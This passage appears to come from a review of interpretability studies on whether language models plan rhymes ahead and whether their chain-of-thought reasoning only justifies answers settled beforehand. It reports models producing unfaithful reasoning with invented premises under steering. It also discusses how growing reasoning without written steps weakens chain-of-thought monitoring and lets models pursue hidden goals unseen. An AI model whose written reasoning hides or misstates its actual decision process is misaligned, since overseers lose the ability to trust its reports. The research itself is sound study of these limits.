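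Lindsey and colleagues report finding features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the transcoder may have had no feature for the planned word, or the model may not have planned one. Their circuits give them a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they publish the successes. The circuits also describe a replacement model that only approximates the original, so the researchers rely on interventions in the original model. They call their examples existence proofs, which show that a model can represent a word many tokens ahead but not how often it does so. Outsiders cannot check the result on the same model because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights.

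### Changing the rhyme in open models

Maar and colleagues therefore looked for a cheaper method that would work on models anyone can download. They chose ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ing" or "-ight", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. They used 85 lines from each family to compute steering vectors and kept 20 for testing. As in their question experiments, they added each vector at one position, here either the last word of the first line or the line break after it. They sampled 1,000 second lines for each of 20 pairs of families, in each of the same 23 models. The team roughly estimated to Manifund, a funding platform, that the computing cost $600 to $800.

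Steering at the last word worked in every model. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often under steering as the original rhyme did without it. The exceptions were the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which were the worst at rhyming without steering. Steering at the line break had a strong effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B, where it was slightly less effective than steering at the last word.

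Individual features in two of the models differ in the same way. The team found them with sparse autoencoders, which decompose hidden states into features much as transcoders decompose an MLP's computation. In Gemma 2 9B, one feature was active on words that rhyme with "night" and at the line break after a first line ending in such a word, but not at the end of the couplet, where no rhyme is due. In Llama 3.1 8B, which cannot be steered at the line break, a similar feature was active on the words but not at the line break after them. After a line ending in "weep", the researchers used features of this kind to steer Gemma 2 9B towards "-ight" at the line break, and the model produced the new rhyme in 832 of 1,000 attempts.

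At the line break, the open models seem to hold mostly a sound rather than a specific word. In one experiment, the team steered the models towards either "night" or "light" after a first line ending in "tight". This changed the chosen word's frequency by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. The team suggests that planning for specific words may need a larger model such as Claude Haiku. Different tools may also explain part of the difference between the open models and Haiku. A transcoder with 30 million features can isolate "rabbit", whereas this experiment relied on averages over a handful of suggestive first lines.

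The team also traced how the rhyme reaches the second line in Gemma 2 9B. They looked for points around the middle of the line where steering at the line break sharply changed the model's prediction. For example, after a first line about "sturdy, reddish brick" and the words "And stood for years, enduring", the model normally favours "every trick". Steered towards "-ain", it favours "sun and rain". The researchers recorded the outputs of two attention heads in the steered run and patched only those outputs into an unsteered run. Let $d$ be the score of the first token of the steered continuation minus that of the normal one. The share of the steering effect that the two heads account for is then

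$$\frac{d_{\text{patched}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}{d_{\text{steered}}-d_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

In the brick couplet, $d$ was −2.6 without steering, 4.61 with the two heads patched and 5.48 with full steering, so the heads recovered 89% of the effect. In three other couplets they recovered 59%, 93% and 66%. In the last, $d$ was still negative after patching, so the model still preferred its normal wording. These four chosen couplets show that very few components can carry much of the rhyme, but they can't establish how general this is.

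Both heads attend to the last word of the first line and the line break throughout the second line, but they affect the prediction only at certain points, usually towards the end. The sound is therefore available to the model at every word, though it rarely affects the prediction of the early ones.

### How far the second line prepares for the rhyme

If a model plans backward from its rhyme, the earlier words of the line should lead to that rhyme. Maar and colleagues test this by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then having the model supply that word again. For example, they check whether a model given only "And stood for years, enduring every" still writes "trick" or another word in "-ick". The baseline is how often words from the nine other rhyme families appear, and every model regenerated the right family more often than that. Lines written under steering also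 led to the new rhyme about as often as normal lines led to theirs, so steering changed more than the last word.

One alternative explanation is that the two lines share a topic. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may well end in "light" whether or not the model prepared for it. Steering partly controls for this because the first line keeps its original topic, but a vector averaged over lines that end in "night" and "light" could carry some of the darkness topic too. The test also doesn't show when the preparation began. A model could pass even if it selected "night" only three words before the end and then wrote "in the" to lead up to it.

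Hanna and Ameisen found roughly this in Qwen-3. They had the 32-billion-parameter model write 985 first lines on 43 topics, then tested how well models of different sizes completed the couplets. The 14-billion-parameter model produced a true rhyme about 60% of the time, or about 80% if matching vowels also counted. They then built circuits for the last word of successful couplets, up to 100 per model.

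The circuits of the larger models show little planning at the start of the second line. Features that mark the approaching end of a line become active near the end of the second line. They direct the model's attention to the end of the first line, where some features mark the line's end and others represent the sound of its last word. The sound features then become active in the second line too, and eventually promote a word that rhymes.

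Several interventions support this account. When the researchers multiplied the features for the approaching end of a line by five, a few tokens into the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens early. Some kept rhyming and produced lines such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the same features cut the larger models' rhyming rate to below 20% on couplets that they had all rhymed correctly before. So did suppressing the features that mark the end of the first line. Preventing just five attention heads from attending to the first line also reduced rhyming considerably, though less.

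To change the rhyme, the researchers multiplied the sound features at the end of the first line by −3 and added those of another couplet at seven times their normal strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, or up to 60% if matching vowels also count. The words before the rhyme also changed, and did so sooner than under ordinary random sampling.

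But the changed words didn't make the new rhyme more likely. When the researchers removed the last word from both the original second line and the steered one and had the steered model complete each, it produced the new rhyme equally often. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that Qwen-3 plans forward but not backward when it completes couplets. Maar and colleagues, however, found backward planning in every model they tested, including models from the same family.

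The two tests measure different things. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the first line was still present and the steering was still on, so the model could retrieve the new sound at the last moment whatever words came before, which could easily have hidden a modest contribution from those words. The regeneration test gives the model only the second line, so it can detect a smaller effect, but it is also more vulnerable to the problem of shared topics. Hanna and Ameisen's rule for selecting sound features also missed many of them, so some of the original rhyme probably survived the steering.

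Their circuits also contain some short-range preparation. In a minority of couplets, a feature for a specific word was active in Qwen-3 14B shortly before the model wrote that word. For example, a "night" feature was active before "in the night". When the researchers amplified features of this kind while the models continued children's stories, the models sometimes wrote a fitting phrase, such as "had a recurring dream" for the "dream" feature. But even for the largest model tested, only about 10% of the outputs contained the word, stayed coherent and had wording that led up to it. Preparing the last few words of a line in this way would be enough to pass the regeneration test, so the two papers' results conflict less than their conclusions do.

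### Readable at the line break, but seldom used there

In *Where's the Plan?* (not to be confused with *What's the Plan?* by Maar and colleagues), Nicole Ma and Nick Rui of Stanford draw a distinction that the other studies mostly leave implicit. They call a hidden state "planning-compatible" if a probe can decode the coming rhyme from it much better than from other positions. They call it "causally active" if replacing it with the state from a run with a different rhyme shifts the output substantially towards that rhyme.

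They began with the control on general text described earlier. Linear probes read hidden states from three models continuing 1,200 varied passages, and a prediction counted as correct if the actual token was among the probe's top five guesses. Accuracy fell steadily with distance, and at eight tokens ahead the probes did no better than token frequencies in any layer of any of the models.

In a similar experiment, the researchers removed the second lines from 1,200 couplets by Claude Sonnet 4.6, had the models write new ones, and trained probes to predict the rhyming word. That word came about eight tokens after the line break on average, but probes at the line break predicted it far better than the general-text probes had predicted the eighth token.

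They take the contrast as a sign that models build representations of later words when the task requires them. However, the target is easier to predict in the couplets. It is always the rhyming word, wherever in the line it falls, and the first line narrows it to a short list, whereas the eighth token of an ordinary passage could be almost anything. A probe that detected "fright" at the end of the first line could learn to guess "night", even if the model had not yet chosen a word. Predicting the rhyme from the last word of the first line alone would have been a better baseline.

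The differences between positions are more informative. Probes did worse at the first token of the second line than at the line break, even though the later token could attend to everything the line break could. In Gemma 3, this gap widened from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen-3 and Llama 3, it was indistinguishable from zero up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest models. Larger models therefore seem to collect information about the rhyme at the line break in particular. As the researchers acknowledge, this could still be passive, with the line break attending strongly to the word before it and no later step using the result.

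To find out, they used activation patching. They wrote five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright" and the same line ending in "fear". They copied a hidden state from the "fear" run into the "fright" run and counted how often the second line then rhymed with "fear", over 20 samples for each pair. The table gives the percentages when they replaced the states of all layers at one position.

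| Model | Patched at the last word | Patched at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 63 | 7 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Of 14 models in three families, only Gemma 3 27B used the rhyme information at the line break. In Llama 3 70B and Qwen-3 32B, a probe could read the coming rhyme there, but replacing the state had almost no effect. A successful probe is therefore not enough to show that a model is planning. As controls, the researchers replaced the last word's state with zeros or with a state from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both replacements produced the new rhyme at most occasionally.

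In Gemma 3 27B, patching the last word one layer at a time worked well in the early layers and stopped working around layer 30. Patching the line break started to work at about the same depth and peaked at layer 33, where 63% of the second lines had the new rhyme. With only five pairs, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 78%, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40% to 90%. The researchers call the shift from the last word to the line break a handoff. By about layer 30 the model has copied the sound to the line break, so changing the last word in later layers has little effect. A cross-check with steering vectors, which used far more first lines, gave rates of 85% to 95% between layers 30 and 40 in Gemma. It again showed no effect at the line break in the largest Qwen and Llama models.

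Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 do most of the copying. The researchers found them by ranking heads by how strongly the line break attends to the last word, and three of the heads attend to almost nothing else. Patching the top one, two or three had almost no effect, while patching five gave the new rhyme 46% of the time. To isolate the route from the last word through these heads, the researchers ran a stricter test. They changed only the state at the last word, recorded the five heads' resulting outputs at the line break, and inserted only those outputs into an otherwise normal run. The new rhyme appeared 57% of the time, about 90% of the effect of replacing the whole state. Using randomly chosen heads or the MLP outputs at the line break had no effect. Five heads worked best of the numbers they tried, which inflates the 90% somewhat, and the small number of pairs makes it a rough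 estimate.

These results agree well with those of Maar and colleagues, who also found an effect at the line break in Gemma 3 27B but not in Qwen-3 or Llama 3. They found one in Gemma 2 9B too, which was not among the 14 models. Neither paper explains why these two Gemma models differ from the others. Size can't be the whole explanation, since Llama 3 70B is much larger than both. Tokenization can't be either, since the smaller Gemma 3 models tokenize text the same way as the largest one.

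### What a change at the last word shows

Maar and colleagues, Hanna and Ameisen, and Ma and Rui could all change the rhyme by intervening at the end of the first line, but that doesn't show that they changed a plan. Editing the prompt so that the first line ends in "fear" instead of "fright" would also make the model try to rhyme with "fear", and this wouldn't show that it had planned its second line before starting it. Replacing the last word's hidden state in an early layer is almost the same edit, because that state contains little except the word. The successful examples printed in *Where's the Plan?* include patches after layers 0, 1 and 2. Maar and colleagues' steering at the last word also worked best in the lower layers.

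The same doubt applies to Hanna and Ameisen's sound features. When a first line ends in "stayed", a feature for "-ayed" at that position represents the sound of a word already on the page. It helps cause a later rhyme, but the state for 30 also helps cause the later numbers when a model goes on to write 32, 34, 36. They call the result forward planning, but their own definition requires the altered state to represent what the model is going to write, and the model may only be using the sound of the previous line to work that out. A person who looks back at "stayed" when the second line is nearly finished, and then thinks of "laid", hasn't planned the line around "laid".

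The line break is a better place to look for a plan because it has no rhyme of its own, so any information there about the sound of the next line must have come from elsewhere in the model's processing. The failure to find an effect there in most models therefore matters, but it is weaker evidence than a success would be, because patching the line break leaves the last word's state unchanged and every later token can still attend to that word. If the model draws on both positions, the last word could override the patch each time.

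Maar and colleagues found that kind of redundancy in Gemma 3 27B. They blocked attention to the last word, to the line break, or to both. The model still rhymed and planned well with either one blocked, though its second lines led to the rhyme most reliably with neither blocked, and it did badly with both blocked. A stronger test for Qwen-3 and Llama 3 would patch the line break while also stopping the second line from attending to the last word. Still, patching the line break succeeded at most 7% of the time in the larger versions of these models, and it should have succeeded fairly often if the line break had a roughly equal share in choosing the rhyme.

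Even in Gemma 3 27B, the line break may contain only a copy of the sound to match. Three of the five heads that do most of the copying read almost exclusively from the last word, the MLPs at the line break seem to add nothing important, and steering towards one particular word works only moderately well. A copy would still be useful preparation, since it makes the rhyme easy to access from later tokens. But it differs from what Lindsey and colleagues found in Claude, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active and the choice between them changed the wording of the line. Their circuit also runs from the last word to the line break, so changing the sound at "it" would presumably have changed Claude's rhyme as well. An effect at the last word therefore can't distinguish a model that plans at the line break from one that looks back later.

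The prompts also differ in ways that affect the comparison. Hanna and Ameisen put the first line inside a chat message that asked for the next line, so several formatting tokens came between the end of the first line and the reply. They intervened at the end of the first line, not the end of the prompt. The prompts in *Where's the Plan?* include the first three words of the second line, such as "and hoped that". Patching couldn't change those words, so the experiment couldn't show whether a new rhyme affects how the line opens.

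### Repeating the experiment on smaller and larger models

Jacopin (2026), in *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?*, tried to reproduce the Claude result with cross-layer transcoders on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. The prompts were four-line verses with only the last word missing. In one, the third line ends in "about" and the fourth begins "And found a hidden passage". Jacopin suppressed the features for "-out" and added a feature for "around" at one position at a time. Intervening at the last position of the prompt raised the probability of "around" from about one in 20 million to 46%, while intervening at any other position had almost no effect.

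The graph looks very similar to the one for Claude, and the first version of the paper presented it as a replication. But according to a correction from July 2026, the intervention works at the last token before the rhyme, not at the line break. In further experiments, the line break was "causally inert" in both models. The intervention therefore changes the next word, which doesn't count as forward planning under Hanna and Ameisen's definition.

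Jacopin also reports that six other methods never produced the intended word in Gemma 2 2B. Some chose transcoder features in a different way, and others used steering vectors or activation patching. Steering vectors did work for Maar and colleagues in models just as small, but they applied the vectors at the last word of the first line and accepted any word with the right sound, while Jacopin applied them at the end of the prompt and aimed for a particular word. Both results would be expected if a small model looks up the sound in the first line when it needs it.

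Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, repeated the carrot couplet test on Claude Opus 4.6, a later and more capable Anthropic model. They trained one language model to describe a hidden state in words and another to reconstruct the hidden state from the description, rewarding the pair for accurate reconstruction. The description of the state at the line break repeatedly mentions a rabbit.

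They then edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into hidden states and used the difference as a steering vector, applied only at the line break. In one sample, the second line became "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". With strong enough steering, "rabbit" disappeared from the end of the line, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common last words. But the steering succeeded only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest they may have steered at the wrong layer, that the plan may be spread over several tokens, or that the description left out part of it.

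The description alone would be weak evidence. The model that writes it could infer a rabbit from a carrot and a rhyme with "grab it", much as a powerful probe can work out an answer itself. The researchers warn that such descriptions often contain false details, and this one quotes a heading, "Foolish poetry!", that isn't in the prompt. Anthropic had also published the couplet in March 2025, so Opus 4.6 may have seen it in training and remembered the ending. But none of these objections explains why an edit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, so often changed the rabbit to a mouse.

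## Answers settled before the written reasoning begins

A model that reasons in writing may need hundreds of tokens to reach its answer, compared with only a few to reach a rhyme. If the model's state at the end of the prompt already contains the answer, the written reasoning may only justify it, though readers tend to assume that the reasoning produced it. Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) call this post-hoc reasoning in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*. Dong and colleagues had already found a hint of it when their probe predicted a model's multiple-choice answer before the model explained it.

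### Yes-or-no questions

Cox and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters on four kinds of yes-or-no question. The models had to spot anachronisms (such as an iPhone on the beaches of Iwo Jima), check a statement about the order of three objects, judge whether an action is socially acceptable, and say whether a sentence about sport is plausible. Each prompt contained four worked examples and ended with "Let's think step by step:".

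The team recorded the hidden state at that last colon, then let the model write its reasoning and its answer. Their probe is about as simple as a probe can be. They took the average state that preceded a "yes" and subtracted the average state that preceded a "no":

$$w=\bar{h}_{\text{yes}}-\bar{h}_{\text{no}}$$

They scored each new question by how closely its hidden state pointed along $w$. The models answered by choosing A or B, and the team randomised which answer each letter stood for, so the probe could not succeed by predicting a letter.

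The accuracies in the table are averages over the five models, and the other columns give the range from the lowest model to the highest.

| Task | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning | Probe AUC | Answers changed when reasoning removed | Answers changed when reasoning falsified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 78.4% | 79.6% | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social norms | 85.8% | 85.6% | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
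| Sport | 72.2% | 81.5% | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 68.6% | 78.2% | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The near-perfect scores on anachronisms are harder to dismiss than most probing results. Qwen 2.5 1.5B got 67% of these questions right after reasoning, yet the probe predicted its answers with an AUC of 0.988. A probe that only recognised anachronisms would have disagreed with the model on many questions, so this one must also track the model's mistakes, unless most of the errors were replies that Cox and colleagues couldn't parse. They did not compare their probe with a predictor trained only on the text, which might learn those mistakes too. But they sampled the reasoning at random, so no predictor applied before the reasoning began could have done this well if different chains of thought had often led to different answers.

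Cox and colleagues observe that the probe does worst on logical deduction, where written reasoning helps most, and infer that the models work out those answers while writing. Their results give this only weak support. Reasoning adds nearly 10 points of accuracy on logic but also more than 9 on sport, where the probe does much better. The logic results for the five models are even the opposite of what we would expect if the inference were right. Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and had the highest AUC, at 0.88, while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and had the lowest, at 0.69. The smaller model was right about 62% of the time with or without reasoning, so it was probably guessing on many questions, and no hidden state can predict a random guess. A low AUC can therefore mean that a model never had a firm answer.

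To test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning, the team took 50 correctly answered questions for each pair of model and task, replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, and had the model finish the sentence "So the best answer is:". The answer changed in at most 20% of cases for 18 of the 20 pairs. The highest rate was 52%, for Gemma 2 9B on the sport task, which is about what guessing would give.

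An answer that survives this test may still not have existed at the colon that ends the prompt. On logical deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept its answer in all 50 cases, though the probe's AUC was only 0.69. The model may have worked out the answer during the several forward passes that the extra words added. The state at the end of the prompt may also have contained the answer in a form that a simple probe can't detect.

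The last column shows results after GPT-5 edited each model's own reasoning as lightly as possible to imply the opposite answer. On anachronisms, every model switched its answer more than half the time, even though the probe could predict the answers almost perfectly in advance and reasoning added little to average accuracy. The models therefore start with a strong leaning rather than a settled answer, and their own reasoning seldom contradicts that leaning.

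### What steering changed

Cox and colleagues then used $w$ as a steering vector, adding a multiple of it to push the model towards "yes" or subtracting one to push it towards "no". For comparison, they added random vectors of the same length at right angles to $w$. The paper plots the flip rates but doesn't list the values. Steering along $w$ changed more answers than the random vectors did in every model and task, and the gap was widest in the two largest models, which the random vectors disturbed less. The random vectors' flip rate generally levelled off around 50%, as it would if the model were guessing. Strong steering also made many replies impossible to parse, so most of the curves stop early.

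When steering changed an answer, the reasoning often changed to support the new answer. In one example, the model had correctly explained why a sentence about Lionel Messi was implausible. When steered towards "yes", it wrote that Messi is a basketball player and concluded that the sentence was plausible. In other cases, the reasoning stayed correct but the conclusion contradicted it. One model wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest.

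Cox and colleagues argue that the invented premises show intact reasoning, since the model had to find a falsehood that would support the new answer, but only a minority of the steered replies fit that description. They had GPT-5-mini classify the replies and published a random sample of 200 classifications to check its consistency. In 47 of these, the wrong answer followed from a false premise. In 40, the premises were true but the answer did not follow. In 108, a premise was false and the answer did not follow either, which looks more like general disruption.

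The larger difficulty is where they steered. If the colon is at position $t_0$, the intervention is

$$h_t \leftarrow h_t+\alpha w \quad\text{for every } t>t_0$$

The steering leaves the state at the colon unchanged and alters the state at every later token, including those where the model writes its answer, so the vector could simply make "yes" more likely at the end. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the final answer phrase. That would show whether the effect can pass through the reasoning. Testing whether the answer depends on what the model computed before it began to write would require changing the state at the colon alone. The experiments show that a direction found in the prompt-end state can influence the answer when added later, but not that the prompt-end state itself fixes the answer.

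It is also unclear how specific the direction is. Converting $w$ for the anachronism task into output tokens gave "impossible" as one of the top tokens. The model may represent a general judgement that something is impossible, which in this task amounts to the answer.

### Reasoning models and decisions to use a tool

The five models had learnt to follow instructions, but not to reason at length. Cox and colleagues also tested GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI that learnt through reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on anachronisms and was considerably lower on the other tasks. Steering had a negligible effect compared with random vectors, even on anachronisms. Cox and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made the answer depend more on the written reasoning. This is plausible, because the training rewards text that improves the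 answer.

But Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found early decisions in two other reasoning models, Qwen3 4B and GLM-Z1 9B. Each model had to decide whether to call an external tool, such as a weather service, or respond in text, and it reasoned in writing before it acted. Probes on the hidden state just before this reasoning predicted the decision with an AUC above 0.90 for both models on each of two benchmarks, and above 0.95 in three of the four cases.

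An AUC of 0.90 measures how well the probe separates the two outcomes, not the share of its predictions that were right. When the team turned the probe's output into a yes-or-no prediction, the prediction before the reasoning agreed with the one at the end more than 80% of the time, and the later prediction matched the model's action almost perfectly. In the remaining cases, either the probe misread the early state or the model changed course while reasoning. The prompt also reveals much of the decision because it lists the available tools, and in some examples that list is empty, so the model has nothing to call.

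The probes did much worse about 5% of the way into the reasoning, then improved to near-perfect prediction at the end. Esakkiraja and colleagues suggest that reasoning introduces uncertainty. Another explanation is that the models typically begin by restating the request, and the states at those tokens may have little to do with the decision. As with the dip that Dong and colleagues found, the drop doesn't necessarily mean that the model lost the information.

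The team built a steering vector from the states before the reasoning and tested it on 100 examples in each direction. The table gives the percentage of decisions that changed under the strongest steering.

| Model and benchmark | From tool call to none | From none to tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, When2Call | 49 | 62 |
| Qwen3 4B, BFCL | 26 | 53 |
| GLM-Z1 9B, When2Call | 11 | 21 |
| GLM-Z1 9B, BFCL | 58 | 79 |

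Steering with a vector from an unrelated true-or-false task changed no decisions, so the effect isn't just a result of disturbing the model. As in the yes-or-no experiments, the reasoning often changed to fit the new decision. When a user wanted to hear "Baby Shark", Qwen3 originally replied that it had no way of playing music. Under steering, its reasoning mentioned that its only tool set the volume, and ended with a decision to set the volume to 100. Two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 When2Call cases in which steering made Qwen3 call a tool. They classified 53 of these as containing invented facts or intentions that supported the call.

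Steering again continued while the model wrote, and this time it was also active while the model processed the prompt. The same steering changed 26% to 62% of Qwen3's decisions with reasoning on, but only 18% to 29% with it off, which suggests that steering during the writing phase matters a good deal. If the vector acted only on a decision the model had already made, reasoning should not have made it more effective. With reasoning, the vector acts on hundreds of extra tokens, and the model reads each steered sentence as it continues writing.

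These results conflict less with the GPT-OSS result than they first appear to. Esakkiraja and colleagues also probed GPT-OSS 20B and could predict its tool decisions well before it reasoned, though the early predictions agreed with the final ones less often than in the other two models. Comparing a request with a list of tools is probably more like spotting an anachronism than like logical deduction. Esakkiraja and colleagues did not steer GPT-OSS because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many parallel sub-networks, and they say such models need a different steering technique. Cox and colleagues' failure may therefore be due to their method. However, GLM-Z1 was also hard to steer on When2Call, so architecture may not be the whole explanation. Nobody in these studies replaced only a reasoning model's state at the end of the prompt and then let the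 model reason undisturbed.

### Putting an answer into the prompt-end state

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas did change the prompt-end state alone, though in models told to answer without reasoning. They tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B on 25 tasks, asking each question twice, once requesting step-by-step reasoning and once requesting only the answer. They then copied hidden states from the reasoning, one at a time, into the last position of the answer-only prompt. On average, 17% of Llama's states and 28% of Qwen's made the model answer correctly.

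For each question, they then averaged the states that had worked ($c^+$) and those that had failed ($c^-$), and combined them into a direction $d=c^+-0.5\,c^-$. Before the model wrote anything, they turned the last state $z$ of the direct prompt to point along $d$, at a single late layer:

$$z\leftarrow \lVert z\rVert\,\frac{d}{\lVert d\rVert}$$

Average accuracy rose from 46% to 85% for Llama and from 52% to 86% for Qwen. Ordinary chain of thought reached 69% and 77% and used about ten times as many tokens.

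This shows how much the prompt-end state can control, but not that it already contained the answer. The full rotation keeps only the original state's length at that layer. The new direction comes from reasoning the model had already written for the same question, and the researchers used the correct answer to decide which states to include. The direction may therefore encode the answer, or at least steer the model away from wrong ones. Using states from the failed group alone lowered accuracy to 9% and 16%. When the researchers averaged the directions over all the questions in a task, accuracy was no better than with the unaltered prompt, so they had not found a direction that improves reasoning in general.

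The altered models did not always answer at once, either. They wrote 19 tokens on average and worked through short intermediate steps when the answer needed calculation. In one arithmetic problem, Llama wrote four short lines and got the right answer, 48, while the direct prompt had led to −40 and the full chain of thought to 80. In that case, the rotation seems to have started a short calculation that the model still completed in writing.

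Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, also failed to find a general direction for correct reasoning. They trained a model with only 3 million parameters to solve Countdown puzzles by writing out a search, including its dead ends. Early in the search, probes predicted better than chance whether the final answer would be right, and their AUC reached about 0.94 by the end. The researchers then steered the model with directions from three methods, one of which directly optimised the vector to make correct answers more likely, but none consistently improved its reasoning. Probes can detect from a model's state that a search is going badly even if that state doesn't contain the move that would fix it, and each puzzle needs a different move.

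### Why easy and hard questions differ

Mehrafarin and Konstas's comparison of the two prompts shows how much the value of written reasoning varies. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Llama, direct | Llama, with reasoning | Qwen, direct | Qwen, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommend a film | 63 | 53 | 66 | 60 |
| Judge a sentence about sport | 74 | 79 | 70 | 75 |
| Work out who is lying | 51 | 92 | 58 | 95 |
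| School maths (GSM8K) | 9 | 85 | 20 | 90 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0 | 66 | 2 | 89 |

A model that can write its answer immediately must have computed at least the answer's first token by the end of the prompt. In multi-step arithmetic, these models could almost never write the correct answer immediately, so the chain of thought usually cannot have been justifying a correct answer they already had.

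The difference is how many steps depend on one another. To recognise that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, a model can retrieve the approximate dates of both at the same time and then compare them. In a long calculation, each operation needs the result of the one before, so the fixed number of layers matters much more, and writing down intermediate results helps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports accuracies of 68% to 95% with at most 32 output tokens on MMLU and ARC, two sets of multiple-choice questions that it classes as solvable in a single pass.

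The same model can therefore explain an answer it has already settled on for one question and work out the answer to the next, in text that looks much the same. An average over a benchmark hides this difference. Suppose the early leaning always matches the final answer on 60% of yes-or-no questions, while on the other 40% the reasoning determines the answer and the early leaning matches it only half the time. The two would agree on 80% of all questions, close to the minimum agreement in the tool-call study, even though the reasoning determined 40% of the answers.

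Xu and colleagues' digit-counting task is a clear example of a hard question, since the probes could not read the answer until the model had counted the last digit. Sampling several chains of thought for a particular question can help show whether its answer was settled before the reasoning began. If the samples often end in different answers, the model's state at the end of the prompt did not determine the result. If they always agree, it may have, although a correct calculation would also give the same answer every time.

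### How much current models can solve without writing

As models improve, they can answer harder problems without written reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt measured this ability in December 2025 in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, using fairly easy maths problems that models had to answer immediately. Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, meaning it got half the problems right when they would take a person that long. The time horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. If that pace had continued, it would have reached about nine minutes by the end of 2026. The human times are rough because Greenblatt had Opus 4.5 estimate them.

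Greenblatt, like Hanna and Ameisen, was concerned about models that could pursue hidden goals without writing them down. But the measurement covers only what a model can do when it must answer immediately. A model that can solve a three-minute problem internally might still work it out in text if allowed to.

A model asked for only an answer may reason anyway, which makes this ability harder to measure. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) therefore compares two kinds of direct answer in 29 open models. In one, the prompt asks for the final answer without working. In the other, the researchers write the opening of the answer and, on most benchmarks, let the model add at most 16 tokens. Even a strict limit doesn't quite isolate the model's state at the end of the prompt, since a three-token answer gives the model three forward passes.

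Several things seem to increase the amount that models can solve this way. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base versions have lower perplexity. Perplexity is a standard measure of next-token prediction, computed from the average cross-entropy loss $\bar{\ell}$ on a body of text:

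$$\text{perplexity}=e^{\bar{\ell}}$$

A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing evenly among eight tokens. Models with lower perplexity, meaning better next-token prediction, also tend to be better at solving problems before they write any tokens. This is almost the opposite of what people usually mean when they say that a model merely predicts the next token. The correlation fits the gradient argument, in which next-token loss rewards useful computation at every position. However, larger models usually have more layers too, and a correlation can't separate the effect of better prediction from the effect of more layers.

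OpenAI also finds that some changes in architecture improve reasoning without written steps. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) gives the example of GPT-6 Astra, which is reportedly a looped transformer. Such a model runs some of its layers more than once per token, so it can complete more consecutive steps before it writes anything. How much a model can work out by the end of the prompt therefore depends partly on its architecture. Partly for this reason, OpenAI expects the written reasoning of more intelligent models to become less useful for monitoring them.

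### Concepts that a model holds but does not write

When a model solves a problem without writing out its reasoning, the answer shows that it did some work internally, but not what the intermediate results were. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published by Anthropic in July 2026, describes a method for reading some of those results. For each word in the vocabulary, the method finds a direction in the hidden states that makes the model more likely to produce that word, immediately or later. Anthropic describes these directions as patterns for what Claude could talk about if asked, not necessarily what it is saying.

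To find the directions, the researchers calculate how a small change to the hidden state $h_{\ell,t}$ after layer $\ell$ at position $t$ would affect the final-layer state at that position and every later one. They average the result over positions and over 1,000 varied prompts:

$$J_\ell=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t$$

Multiplying a hidden state by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. Because $J_\ell$ is an average, the list shows which words such a state tends to make the model output in general, rather than which words it will output in this particular reply. The researchers call this technique the Jacobian lens. They use the term J-space for the set of states that can be formed by combining a few of these word directions.

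When asked to count to five and introspect deeply, Claude Sonnet 4.5 simply counted. In the middle layers, the lens showed words such as "thoughts" and "consciousness", as well as "halfway" and "done", which track the progress of the count. In the last few layers, it showed the next number instead. "Halfway" appeared in neither the prompt nor the reply, so the model was representing its place in the task rather than predicting a coming token.

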